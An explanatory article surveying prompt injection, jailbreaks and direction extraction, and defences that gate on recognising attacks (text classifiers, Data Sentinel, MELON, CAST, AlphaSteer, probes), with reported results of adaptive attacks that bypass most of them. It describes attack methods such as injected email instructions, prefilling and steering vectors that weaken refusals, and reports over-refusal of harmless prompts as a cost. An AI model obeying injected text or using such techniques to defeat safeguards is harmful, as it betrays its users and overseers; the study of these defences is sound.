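# Recognition gates against prompt injection and direction extraction, and how adaptive attackers test them

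## The two attacks and what the attacker can reach

Developers train large language models to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Companies then connect these models to email, calendars and bank accounts, and a model that can call such tools is known as an agent. Two kinds of attack target these models. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. In direction extraction, an attacker who has a copy of the model finds, among its internal numbers, a vector that can switch off one of its safeguards. One proposed protection against both is a recognition gate, a component that applies a defence only when it classifies an input as an attack.

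### Instructions and data in one string

An application that uses a language model usually combines instructions from the developer and the user with the data those instructions apply to. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as $F(p \,\|\, d)$, where the model $F$ receives the prompt $p$ and the data $d$ as one concatenated string. If $d$ contains instructions, nothing in the concatenation stops the model from following them.

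A model can wrongly act on a request inside its data even when there is no attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes an email client that runs on the model Phi-3-medium. Its instructions are to summarise and send emails at the user's request, and never to act on requests inside an email. Daniel, a colleague, emails the user about a team-building event and asks for confirmation by email. The user asks only for a summary, but the model sends Daniel the confirmation.

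Suppose Daniel's email, which he wrote to a person, also had a line asking the assistant to send the confirmation itself. When the user asks for a summary, the application pastes the email below the request. The model then predicts what comes next in a single text that contains two requests, one from the user and one from Daniel. If the model predicts a call to the email function, the application carries it out, because the call looks the same as one the user wanted. This is an indirect prompt injection, because Daniel's instruction reached the model through an email. It could also have come through a web page or the output of a tool. It is harmless here because Daniel only gets a confirmation, but the mechanism would be the same if he had asked for a copy of the inbox.

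Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. The US standards institute NIST compares the two flaws in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, because in both cases data and instructions arrive without separate channels. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he argues that a database processes commands and stored data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, so there is no underlying distinction for a fix to enforce. He considers it quite possible that prompt injection will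 never be fully mitigated.

Developers put delimiters around untrusted text and use role tags to label each passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these marks as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a passage sounds than on its tag, which may be part of the reason the marks fall short.

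How well a given model keeps the two apart is measurable. Zverev and colleagues take a short probe instruction $x$, put it once among the instructions $s$ and once among the data $d$, and compare the model $g$'s outputs:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of how far two distributions of outputs differ, and the average runs over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that only concatenates its inputs scores zero, because it cannot distinguish the two placements. In practice, the researchers look for a word in the reply that shows the model answered the probe. For example, they might ask a model to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch that ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the question instead of treating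 it as part of the text to classify. Across 9,160 such items, none of the models they tested in 2024 reached high separation, and the standard remedies either helped little or made the models less useful.

A deeper repair would build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the numerical code of every data token before the model processes it, so the same word has a different code in the data than in the instructions. They report much better separation with no loss of performance. But the method changes the model's architecture, so a company that rents somebody else's model can't use it.

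### Injection and jailbreak

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes jailbreaking as working against the intent of the model's designer, and prompt injection as an outsider working against the intent of the user. The harm from jailbreaks is mostly content that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, while injections harm a particular person, for example by deleting their files or emailing their private data to someone else.

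Usage of "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" is not entirely settled. NIST files jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks" and notes that injected text can itself carry a jailbreak. The distinction is still useful for recognising attacks. A request for help with a weapon looks suspicious wherever it comes from, but a request to send a confirmation email is ordinary from the user and an attack from a stranger, though the words may be identical. For this reason, Zverev and colleagues (2024) doubt that training a model to reject harmful prompts can solve injection, which depends on the source of the instruction.

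### Directions inside the model

Direction extraction works on what happens between input and output. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. The residual stream is the running list that all the layers share: each layer reads it and adds something to it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes one layer's work in a form that simplifies to

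$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention mechanism contributes (information from other tokens) and $m_\ell$ is what its feed-forward network contributes. Since the model chooses its next token from this running total, an edit to the stream changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) notes. And since the layers work by addition, whoever runs the model can add one more term.

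A direction is a vector in this space that tracks a behaviour and can change it when someone adds or removes it. A widely used way to estimate one, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), is the difference in means, which is the mean activation on one class of inputs minus the mean activation on another:

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}$$

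Imagine a residual stream of only two numbers. It averages (5, 1) on inputs that lead a model to reply in rhyme and (2, 1) on inputs that lead it to reply in prose, so the difference is (3, 0). Subtracting cancels what the two classes share and leaves what sets them apart, including accidental differences. If the rhyming inputs were also all about the sea, part of the result would reflect that topic. Steering adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to the stream while the model runs, where $v_\ell$ is this difference and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push.

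A vector can be useful for detecting a behaviour without being able to change it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which describes a defence against indirect injection, reports two directions that cleanly separated attacks from ordinary content but had no causal effect on whether the model obeyed.

When a direction does control a model's behavior, adding it and subtracting it have opposite effects. Russinovich fitted one on pairs of episodes that differed in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. Subtracting it made models follow injections less often. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, raised the share of attacked episodes in which the model obeyed from 0.135 to 0.558. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports the same two-way effect for refusals. The training left a direction in the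 model Qwen3-8B. Adding that direction to the untrained version made it start refusing jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained version made it comply again. At moderate strengths, the untrained model still answered harmless prompts almost always, but at the strongest setting it refused about 21% of them.

Defenders and attackers can therefore use the same arithmetic, if they have the access it requires. A defender may use it to strengthen a refusal or, as in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, to remove a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour planted during training. An attacker may use it to find the direction behind a safeguard and weaken it.

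### Three levels of access

The weakest attacker can only write something that the model will later read, such as a web page or an email. Russinovich describes this attacker as controlling content that comes back through the agent's tools, but not the system prompt, the user's request, the tools themselves or the servers. NIST calls this capability resource control. It permits only indirect prompt injection, though that may still give the attacker a lot of access if the agent is well connected.

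The next level is black-box access, where the attacker can send inputs to the defended system and see its outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish systems that also reveal the probabilities behind each token from those that return only text. Black-box access permits jailbreaks, where the attacker is a user. It also permits trial and error against the defence, because the attacker learns a little from each reply about what got through. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *INSEP* that a company hosting a model can still filter inputs, limit the rate of queries, monitor its customers and cut them off.

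An attacker who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, has white-box access. He can read every activation and compute gradients, which measure how a small change to any input or weight would alter the result. This level of access permits direction extraction and also lets him edit the model. Brugere and colleagues add that he has effectively unlimited time and computing power to work offline. A gate that runs as separate software on the operator's servers does nothing against him, because he has no reason to install it. Any protection has to be in the weights themselves, so released models are a separate problem.

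The levels combine in practice. Many agents run on models whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker can test an injection on their own copy and then use it against someone else's assistant. They still need a way to get that assistant to read the text. Russinovich points out that open weights don't give the attacker any of the agent's tools, passwords or infrastructure.

### Gates, attackers and scores

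"Recognition gate" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Papers use the terms detectors, filters, guards or conditional steering, which changes a model's activations along a direction only when the input passes some test. Russinovich uses the word "gates", but partly for the pass/fail checks that a candidate direction must clear before anyone deploys it. Here, a gate can be a classifier that reads the text, a second language model that acts as a judge, or a probe on the activations. A linear probe is little more than a direction with a threshold. An always-on defence, by contrast, treats every input of a given kind alike, for example by subtracting a fixed vector from everything that an agent's tools return. Subtracting the vector only from passages that look hostile would need a gate.

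Two test beds recur in the evidence on gates. One is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a workplace, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace, where an agent carries out ordinary tasks while some of the data it reads contains injections. Ordinary code then checks whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a later count of more than 900 combinations.

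For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not asked for. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, and the 208,095 distinct prompts among them are now a public dataset.

The contestants were adaptive attackers. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it, whereas a static attack is fixed before the defence is known. Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants how each defence worked, reported which objectives each email had met, and did not penalise failed attempts. They withheld the assistant's replies and its system prompt. Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the attacker's situation rather than the text, so replaying the same emails against a newer defence is a static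 attack, however ingenious the emails are.

Nasr and colleagues also assume that a serious adaptive attacker has ample computing power. They borrow this assumption from cryptography, where the enemy is presumed to know the design and have the computers to exploit it. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

The basic score is the attack success rate, but its denominator varies. In AgentDojo it is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met. In LLMail-Inject it is the share of submissions that made the assistant call the tool correctly and also evaded the defence. These rates can differ greatly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. AgentDojo allows for this by optionally counting a case as a success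 for the attacker if any of several attacks succeeds. The definition of success also matters. Russinovich distinguishes runs in which the model performed the injected action from runs in which it delivered the attacker's exact payload, which is a stricter standard.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the system does little at all. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. An assistant that refuses every request never carries out an attack, but it also completes no user tasks. AgentDojo therefore also measures benign utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent still completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

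A gate's false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it mistakes for attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated the classifiers in their contest to keep this rate below 5%. Because attacks are rare in most inboxes, even a 5% rate can block far more ordinary emails than attacks. If ten of 10,000 emails are attacks, a gate with that rate would stop about 500 ordinary emails and at most ten attacks.

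## The case for recognising an attack before acting on it

The simplest way to make a model refuse more jailbreaks is to add the direction for refusal to its activations on every input. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on three small models with public weights, using seven known kinds of jailbreak. This steering blocked every attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 99.4% of attacks on Gemma-2-9B. But it also made the models much worse at harmless tasks. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, fell from 79% to zero. The share of harmless questions Llama answered in a test for excessive caution fell from 92.4% to 4%.

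In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model, which then declined a harmless request to name two countries that use the euro. When they added a gate to control when the vector was applied, the model answered, although it listed the European Union as the first country.

The main argument for a gate is that it keeps the defence away from most honest requests. If a defence makes honest replies worse by $c$ on average when it runs on every input, putting it behind a gate with a false positive rate of $f$ reduces the average loss to $fc$. Suppose a gate in front of Gemma's refusal vector had wrongly flagged 5% of the maths problems. The model would have failed those and answered the rest as usual, so its score would have dropped from 79% to about 75% instead of to zero. A gate also lets a developer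 choose a harsher defence, because it will affect few honest users.

A gate gives no protection against the attacks it misses, whereas an always-on defence acts on those too. A gate is also less useful when the always-on defence would do little harm to honest users. A refusal vector is an especially blunt defence because its purpose is to make the model decline, so a gate has more harm to prevent.

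Recognition gates also have practical advantages. Nasr and colleagues, who set out to break such detectors, explain that detectors appeal to developers because they leave the base model unchanged and a single guardrail could stop many kinds of attack. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can put a filter in front and replace that filter when new attacks appear. Lee and colleagues add that what counts as harmful varies between products. Medical advice may be out of place in one chatbot but the purpose of another, and a gate lets each operator set its own rule without training a separate model.

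### Classifiers that read the text

Some gates check only the text. Nasr and colleagues examined four of these: a detector from the company Protect AI, PromptGuard (part of an open-source guardrail system called LlamaFirewall), PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary, so outsiders know little about how it works. The other three are versions of BERT, a small language model used mostly for labelling text, trained further on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known jailbreaks or injections. They differ slightly in training data and size.

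The trained classifier scores a passage by how much it resembles an attack. If it flags the passage, the application suppresses the reply and shows a stock refusal. An operator can also use the classifier to check the model's output. This works better against jailbreaks than against injections, because an injection may produce an ordinary call to the email function.

Input classifiers have similar difficulty with a line like Daniel's request for a confirmation. A classifier that receives only the email cannot check what the user wanted. It could learn to flag any request for an action, but many ordinary emails contain one.

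Nasr and colleagues found that many of the injections that got past these detectors contained nothing obviously harmful and made no clear attempt to override the user. They argue that a detector could not flag such text, especially out of context, without producing many more false positives. The detectors they tested already had a higher false positive rate than the other defences in their study, and attackers who adapted to them mostly got through.

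### Checks the attacker cannot see

Another family of gates tests what a passage does to a model rather than how it looks. Data Sentinel, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, uses a second language model as a detector. The application tells the detector to repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted data. If the detector repeats the key, the application treats the data as safe. If it doesn't, the application flags the data, because something in it has probably diverted the detector from its task.

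Without fine-tuning, the detector might also fail this test on harmless data, for example by answering a question that happens to be in an email. Data Sentinel therefore fine-tunes it with a minimax objective, training it against the injections most likely to fool it while trying to keep false alarms low. The paper reports that the detector caught almost all attacks, including some adapted to it. The method assumes that any text capable of diverting the main model will also divert the detector, although they are different models with different tasks.

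MELON runs the main model twice. It records every tool call in the first, normal run, then replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the model repeats any of those tool calls in the second run, MELON infers that the instruction came from the tool output and flags an injection.

In Daniel's case, the user asks for a summary of the email, but the model sends Daniel a confirmation. MELON then removes the user's request and shows the model the email again. The model still sends the confirmation, so the instruction must have come from the email. If the user had asked for the confirmation and Daniel's email had only given the date of the event, the model would have sent the confirmation in the first run but not in the second.

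This method has an advantage over a text classifier because it takes account of what the user wanted. It detects even a polite, ordinary sentence if that sentence makes the model act. But some honest requests would also trigger the check. If the user tells the assistant to do whatever Daniel's email asks, the confirmation is legitimate, but the model may well repeat it in the second run. The method also requires running the model twice and assumes that an injection works whatever the user has asked for.

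Both checks rely partly on secrecy. An attacker who doesn't know about the secret key or the replacement request has no reason to write text that affects the model differently when either is present. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless bypassed both checks.

### Conditional steering

A gate can also read the model's activations. This requires control of the machine that runs the model, so it is no use to a company that only rents access. In return it is cheap, because the model computes the activations anyway. Lee and colleagues call their version conditional activation steering, or CAST. It rests on the observation that different kinds of prompt leave distinct patterns in a model's hidden states. Their method uses two vectors: a behaviour vector $v$, which makes the model refuse, and a condition vector $c$, which stands for the kind of prompt it should refuse. The update is

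$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha\,v$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, and $g$ is the gate:

$$g(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along the condition vector $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and that part. The cosine is near 1 when almost all of $h$ lies along $c$ and near 0 when almost none of it does.

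A simple example has a hidden state of only two numbers, a condition vector of (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5. The state (3, 4) has length 5 and its part along the condition vector is (3, 0), so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.60 and the gate opens. The state (2, 4) has length of about 4.47 and its part along the condition vector is (2, 0), so the cosine is about 0.45 and the gate stays shut. If the behaviour vector is (0, −1) and the strength is 2, the first state becomes (3, 2) and the second does not change.

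Only the direction of the state matters. The state (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4) but has the same cosine, so it also opens the gate. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would open the gate for all three states. An operator can lower the threshold to make the system more cautious, but this causes more false alarms.

To find the condition vector for harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues generated 90 prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, 4,050 in total, and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the model's hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt and took the line along which the two groups differed most. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant reply, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They then searched for the layer, threshold and side of the threshold that best separated harmful from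 harmless prompts. The search included the side because harmful prompts may fall above or below the threshold, depending on the layer. In one model, the gate worked best at layer 7 and opened when the similarity was below 0.048.

CAST leaves the model's weights unchanged, and most of its experiments take less than an hour to repeat. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, adds that the check runs only while the model reads the prompt, to save computation. The gate therefore decides before the model starts writing.

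In a test on 450 harmful and 500 harmless unseen prompts, CAST raised the small Qwen model's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, which had hardly any safety training, the rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. However, none of the harmful requests were disguised.

Lee and colleagues also combined conditions, so that a model refuses a prompt that matches either hate speech or legal advice, for example. They also reversed the gate, so that the model refuses every prompt that does not match. With a condition vector for health, it answers only health questions. An operator then no longer needs a list of attacks, and the reversed gates also refused kinds of request that were missing from the training data, such as gambling advice. They worked best when the permitted topic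 was very unlike the others. Confining a model to legal opinions was harder than confining it to hate speech.

### A gate without a threshold

Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer method applies one formula to every input, and the formula is built to change the activations very little when the input is harmless. The method has no explicit yes-or-no test, but it still makes a recognition decision, because the size of the change depends on whether the activations look like those of ordinary prompts.

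The method first collects the activations of many harmless prompts in a matrix $H_b$ and looks for directions along which these activations have almost no component. Together, such directions form what mathematicians call the null space. A matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this space, so harmless activations come out close to zero. A second matrix, $\tilde\Delta$, then learns to turn whatever is left of a harmful activation into the refusal vector $r$. When the model runs, its hidden state becomes

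$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde\Delta P h$$

with $Ph \approx 0$ for harmless prompts and $\tilde\Delta P h \approx r$ for harmful ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Suppose again that a hidden state has two numbers, and that the second is always 0 for harmless prompts, giving states such as (3, 0) and (5, 0). Then $P$ sets the first number to 0 and keeps the second. A jailbreak gives the state (3, 2), which $P$ reduces to (0, 2), and $\tilde\Delta$ has learned to map that to a refusal vector of (4, 0). At a strength of 1, the jailbreak's state moves to (7, 2) and the harmless states don't move. A doubtful input at (3, 1) moves half as far, to (5, 1).

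Real activations have thousands of numbers, and harmless prompts use every direction at least a little. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions that harmless prompts use least as if they were empty. This works as long as the harmless prompts that users send resemble those in the sample. A new kind of harmless request could have a component in the directions treated as empty, and the method would push the model towards refusing it.

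The results on Llama-3.1-8B show how the approaches compare in Sheng and colleagues' tests:

| Defence | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless questions answered | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

AlphaSteer did worst against jailbreaks that encode the request in a cipher, blocking 63% of them. On the two other models it blocked over 97% of attacks, again with little loss elsewhere. Sheng and colleagues generated the attacks by applying published methods to 100 harmful questions and did not design new ones against AlphaSteer.

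CAST scored zero in maths on this model and on the other two. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate, which apparently mistook maths problems for malicious prompts. If so, the result shows that the saving in the first argument depends on the gate recognising honest requests as honest. A gate that handles everyday questions well can still fail on a whole category of work that its builders did not check.

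The table may understate CAST's performance, since Sheng and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) in turn compares AlphaSteer with the method it introduces, and reports that the new method balances safety and ability better on three models, with an especially large gap on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Probes before and during the reply

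Probe-gated steering replaces CAST's similarity test with a linear probe trained on labelled activations. The system applies the probe to the prompt's activations at an early layer and, if the score passes a threshold, adds the full refusal vector at a later layer. Only the calculation of $g(h)$ changes in the formula for conditional steering.

Mitra (2026) compared this method with the others in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* in June 2026. Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and, in a note dated November 2026, described the empirical results as unsupported. The following numbers are therefore only a record of what the study first reported.

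The design had five conditions: no defence, a refusal vector on every input (static steering), CAST, AlphaSteer and probe-gated steering. Mitra applied each to seven models with between 7 and 31 billion parameters and tested them with five kinds of jailbreak:

- GCG, which adds a string of characters found by automated search;
- AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts by trial and selection;
- DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fiction;
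- intent laundering, which rewords the request to remove its warning signs;
- prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's own reply so that it continues in the same spirit.

The test used 40 prompts for each kind of attack, except intent laundering, which had 20. It also used 50 harmless prompts to count false alarms. The attack success rate was the share of attack prompts that produced harmful content.

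The defences in the study were also simpler than the originals. Mitra's CAST compared activations with a harmless reference instead of a vector for harmful prompts, and the study trained the vectors on 40 harmful and 40 harmless examples. So even if the code had been correct, the comparison would have been better evidence about the general designs than about the systems their developers built.

On Mistral-7B, the reported success rates without a defence were 30% for GCG, 95% for AutoDAN, 10% for DeepInception, 20% for intent laundering and 68% for prefilling. AlphaSteer reduced the first four to zero but left prefilling at 50%. With CAST or probe-gated steering, AutoDAN still succeeded at least 95% of the time and prefilling at least 63%. Static steering reduced these rates only to 73% and 53%. On Llama-3.1-8B, where GCG and AutoDAN rarely worked even without a defence, AlphaSteer again let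 through half of the prefilling attacks, and static steering appeared to raise prefilling's success rate from 53% to 75%. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, none of the defences made much difference to any attack.

These results led to a second probe. All the gates in the comparison relied on the prompt. In a prefilling attack, however, the reply has already begun in a cooperative tone when the gate runs, and Mitra argued that this can make the activations resemble those of a model complying with a harmless request. The new probe therefore reads the hidden states at the first five tokens the model itself generates. If it detects a harmful reply, the system stops and prints a refusal. Mitra reported that this reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 53% to zero on Llama and from 68% to 8% on Mistral.

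The new probe reportedly flagged none of the 50 harmless prompts. The probe that reads the prompt did worse, and the two-probe system wrongly flagged between 14% and 22%. Mitra also described probes that looked perfect on their training data but flagged 80–100% of harmless prompts from other sources, until adding 150 varied harmless examples cut the rate to 1% or less. The withdrawal covers these figures too.

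Mitra still defends a theoretical argument. If a gate at a single layer stays shut whenever the activation falls within a region it treats as harmless, an attacker who can produce an activation in that region gets past the gate. Checking again at every token doesn't help if the activation stays there. This follows from how such gates work, so the coding errors don't affect it. But it doesn't show that an attacker can produce such an activation and still get a harmful answer. The prefilling experiments were supposed to show that, and they no longer count as evidence.

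### A comparison that still stands

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, offer a better comparison of gated and ungated steering. They did not propose any of the methods they tested. For each of four small models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had actually answered, so there was a real failure to repair. They then had another language model write 29 variations on each prompt. Nineteen kept the harmful intent but changed the wording, spelling or language. Five kept the structure of the request but made it harmless, and five reused its alarming words in a harmless question. The harmless variations are a deliberately hard test for a gate because they resemble an attack in structure or wording but not in intent.

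Canesse and colleagues tested a refusal vector on every input, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of the push according to a signal of harmfulness. They also measured each model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Defence | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless variations answered | Change in MMLU score (points) |
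|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| Refusal vector on every input | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |

These results support the case for gates. The ungated vector refused the most harmful prompts, but it also refused almost half of the harmless variations and lowered the exam score the most. The three selective methods gave 5 to 18 points less protection but let the model answer most of the harmless questions. CAST had almost no effect on the exam, which suggests that its score of zero in maths in Sheng and colleagues' study came from their setup or from something particular to those problems, and isn't inherent to the method.

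The averages combine very different results from different models. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but lost 26.3 points on the harmless variations. A developer who checked the gate on general questions alone would have concluded that it did no damage. AlphaSteer on Llama rarely refused a harmless question because it contained alarming words, but it often refused harmless requests that had the same structure as a harmful one. False alarms should be rarer in ordinary use than in this test, since most real requests look nothing like an attack. They would mainly affect people whose honest work involves dangerous subjects.

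A single false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which honest requests were used to measure it. The harmful prompts here were static attacks, like the jailbreaks in Sheng and colleagues' study.

### Gates for single tokens and single neurons

CAST makes one decision and then applies the whole refusal vector. Newer methods make finer-grained decisions. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, replaces the choice between 0 and 1 with a steering strength in between, which a probe calculates separately for each token. DSAS therefore steers a slightly suspicious token only a little, and an operator can later see which tokens triggered the steering.

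Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also select which of the numbers in the hidden state to change. They call each of these numbers a neuron. When a gate like CAST's opens, it changes all of them, including those that have nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour and those that are already where the developer wants them. Changing these can't reduce the behaviour, the argument goes, and it may damage the model's other abilities. GAPS adds two masks to the formula:

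$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big)\odot v$$

Each mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A neuron changes only if its entry is 1 in both masks.

The first mask, $m^{\text{sep}}$, is fixed in advance. For each neuron, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the chance that a random example of the unwanted behaviour gives it a higher value than a random example of the wanted one. A chance of 0.5 means the neuron carries no information about the difference. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep only neurons whose chance is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

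The second mask, $m^{\text{post}}$, changes as the model generates text. It treats a neuron's values as following one bell curve in unwanted text and another in wanted text, and selects the neuron when its current value is more likely under the first curve. For example, if a neuron averages 4 in toxic text and 0 in polite text, with the same spread in both, then a value of 3 is more typical of toxic text and a value of 1 is more typical of polite text. GAPS would change the 3 but leave the 1 alone, even if the main gate has opened.

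Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on two small models by trying to prevent toxic language and mentions of particular topics, such as football or clouds. They compared the methods at settings that kept the loss of general ability within the same limit. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering. DSAS reduced this to 3.52% alone and 0.48% with GAPS, while CAST reduced it to 3.70% alone and 2.14% with GAPS. Most of the improvement came from the second mask. With CAST, the second mask alone was slightly better than both masks together at keeping Gemma off a given topic.

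The gain comes from doing less damage per push, which allows a stronger push. This could also reduce the harm from false alarms, when an honest request opens the gate by mistake. Fereidouni and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or injections, so the effect on actual attacks is unknown. In the formula, both masks multiply $g(h)$, so they have no effect if an attack keeps the main gate shut.

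## What happened when attackers adapted to the gates

Most of the tests described so far used static attacks. Researchers working on image classifiers found years ago that such tests can be misleading. A slight alteration to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, so some researchers proposed adding a second classifier to detect altered images. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of these detectors, showing that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector together. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented more defences in 2018, and their work helped establish the rule that only attackers who adapt to a defence can test it properly. Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has largely overlooked this rule.

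The reason for the rule applies to any gate. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that make a model do what the attacker wants, and $B$ the set of inputs that the gate lets through. A static test takes known attacks from $A$ and counts how many fall in $B$. An adaptive attacker needs only one member of $A \cap B$ and can search for it. Even if a gate catches every known attack, $A \cap B$ may still contain many inputs that nobody has yet had a reason to write.

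### Twelve defences under attack

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, in a study accepted by the computer security conference USENIX Security for 2026. The attackers were gradient-based programs, a language model trained by trial and error, a search in which a language model kept revising earlier attempts, and more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to do best. They checked the successes by hand because an attacking model can learn to earn a high score without breaking the defence.

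Six of the twelve defences are always on, and these failed too. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to make the user's task clearer. On AgentDojo, the static attack succeeded against them in as few as 1% of test cases, while the adaptive search succeeded in 95% or more on three of the four base models. RPO adds an optimised safety prompt against jailbreaks, and the attackers got past it in up to 98% of cases. The other three train the model on examples of attacks. Static attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded in 2% of cases and adaptive attacks in 96%, while Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case tested.

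The remaining six are the four text classifiers, Data Sentinel and MELON, all gates from the previous section. The table shows results for five of them on AgentDojo, with Gemini-2.5 Pro as the agent's model. An adaptive attack counts as a success on a test case if the search found a working injection within 800 queries.

| Gate | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
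|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly affected even the static attack. PIGuard stopped the static attack completely and resisted the adaptive search best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many user tasks as it did without a gate. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such resistance would survive if the operator tuned the detector to an acceptable false positive rate. The gates raised the attacker's median number of queries from 13 to between 20 and 46. These medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the extra work for the attacker, especially against PIGuard.

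In the same tests on GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even without a gate, so any gate would have appeared to block every attack. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases both without a gate and behind PromptGuard, compared with 56% behind Model Armor and 49% behind PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate on this model too, though they did not test that.

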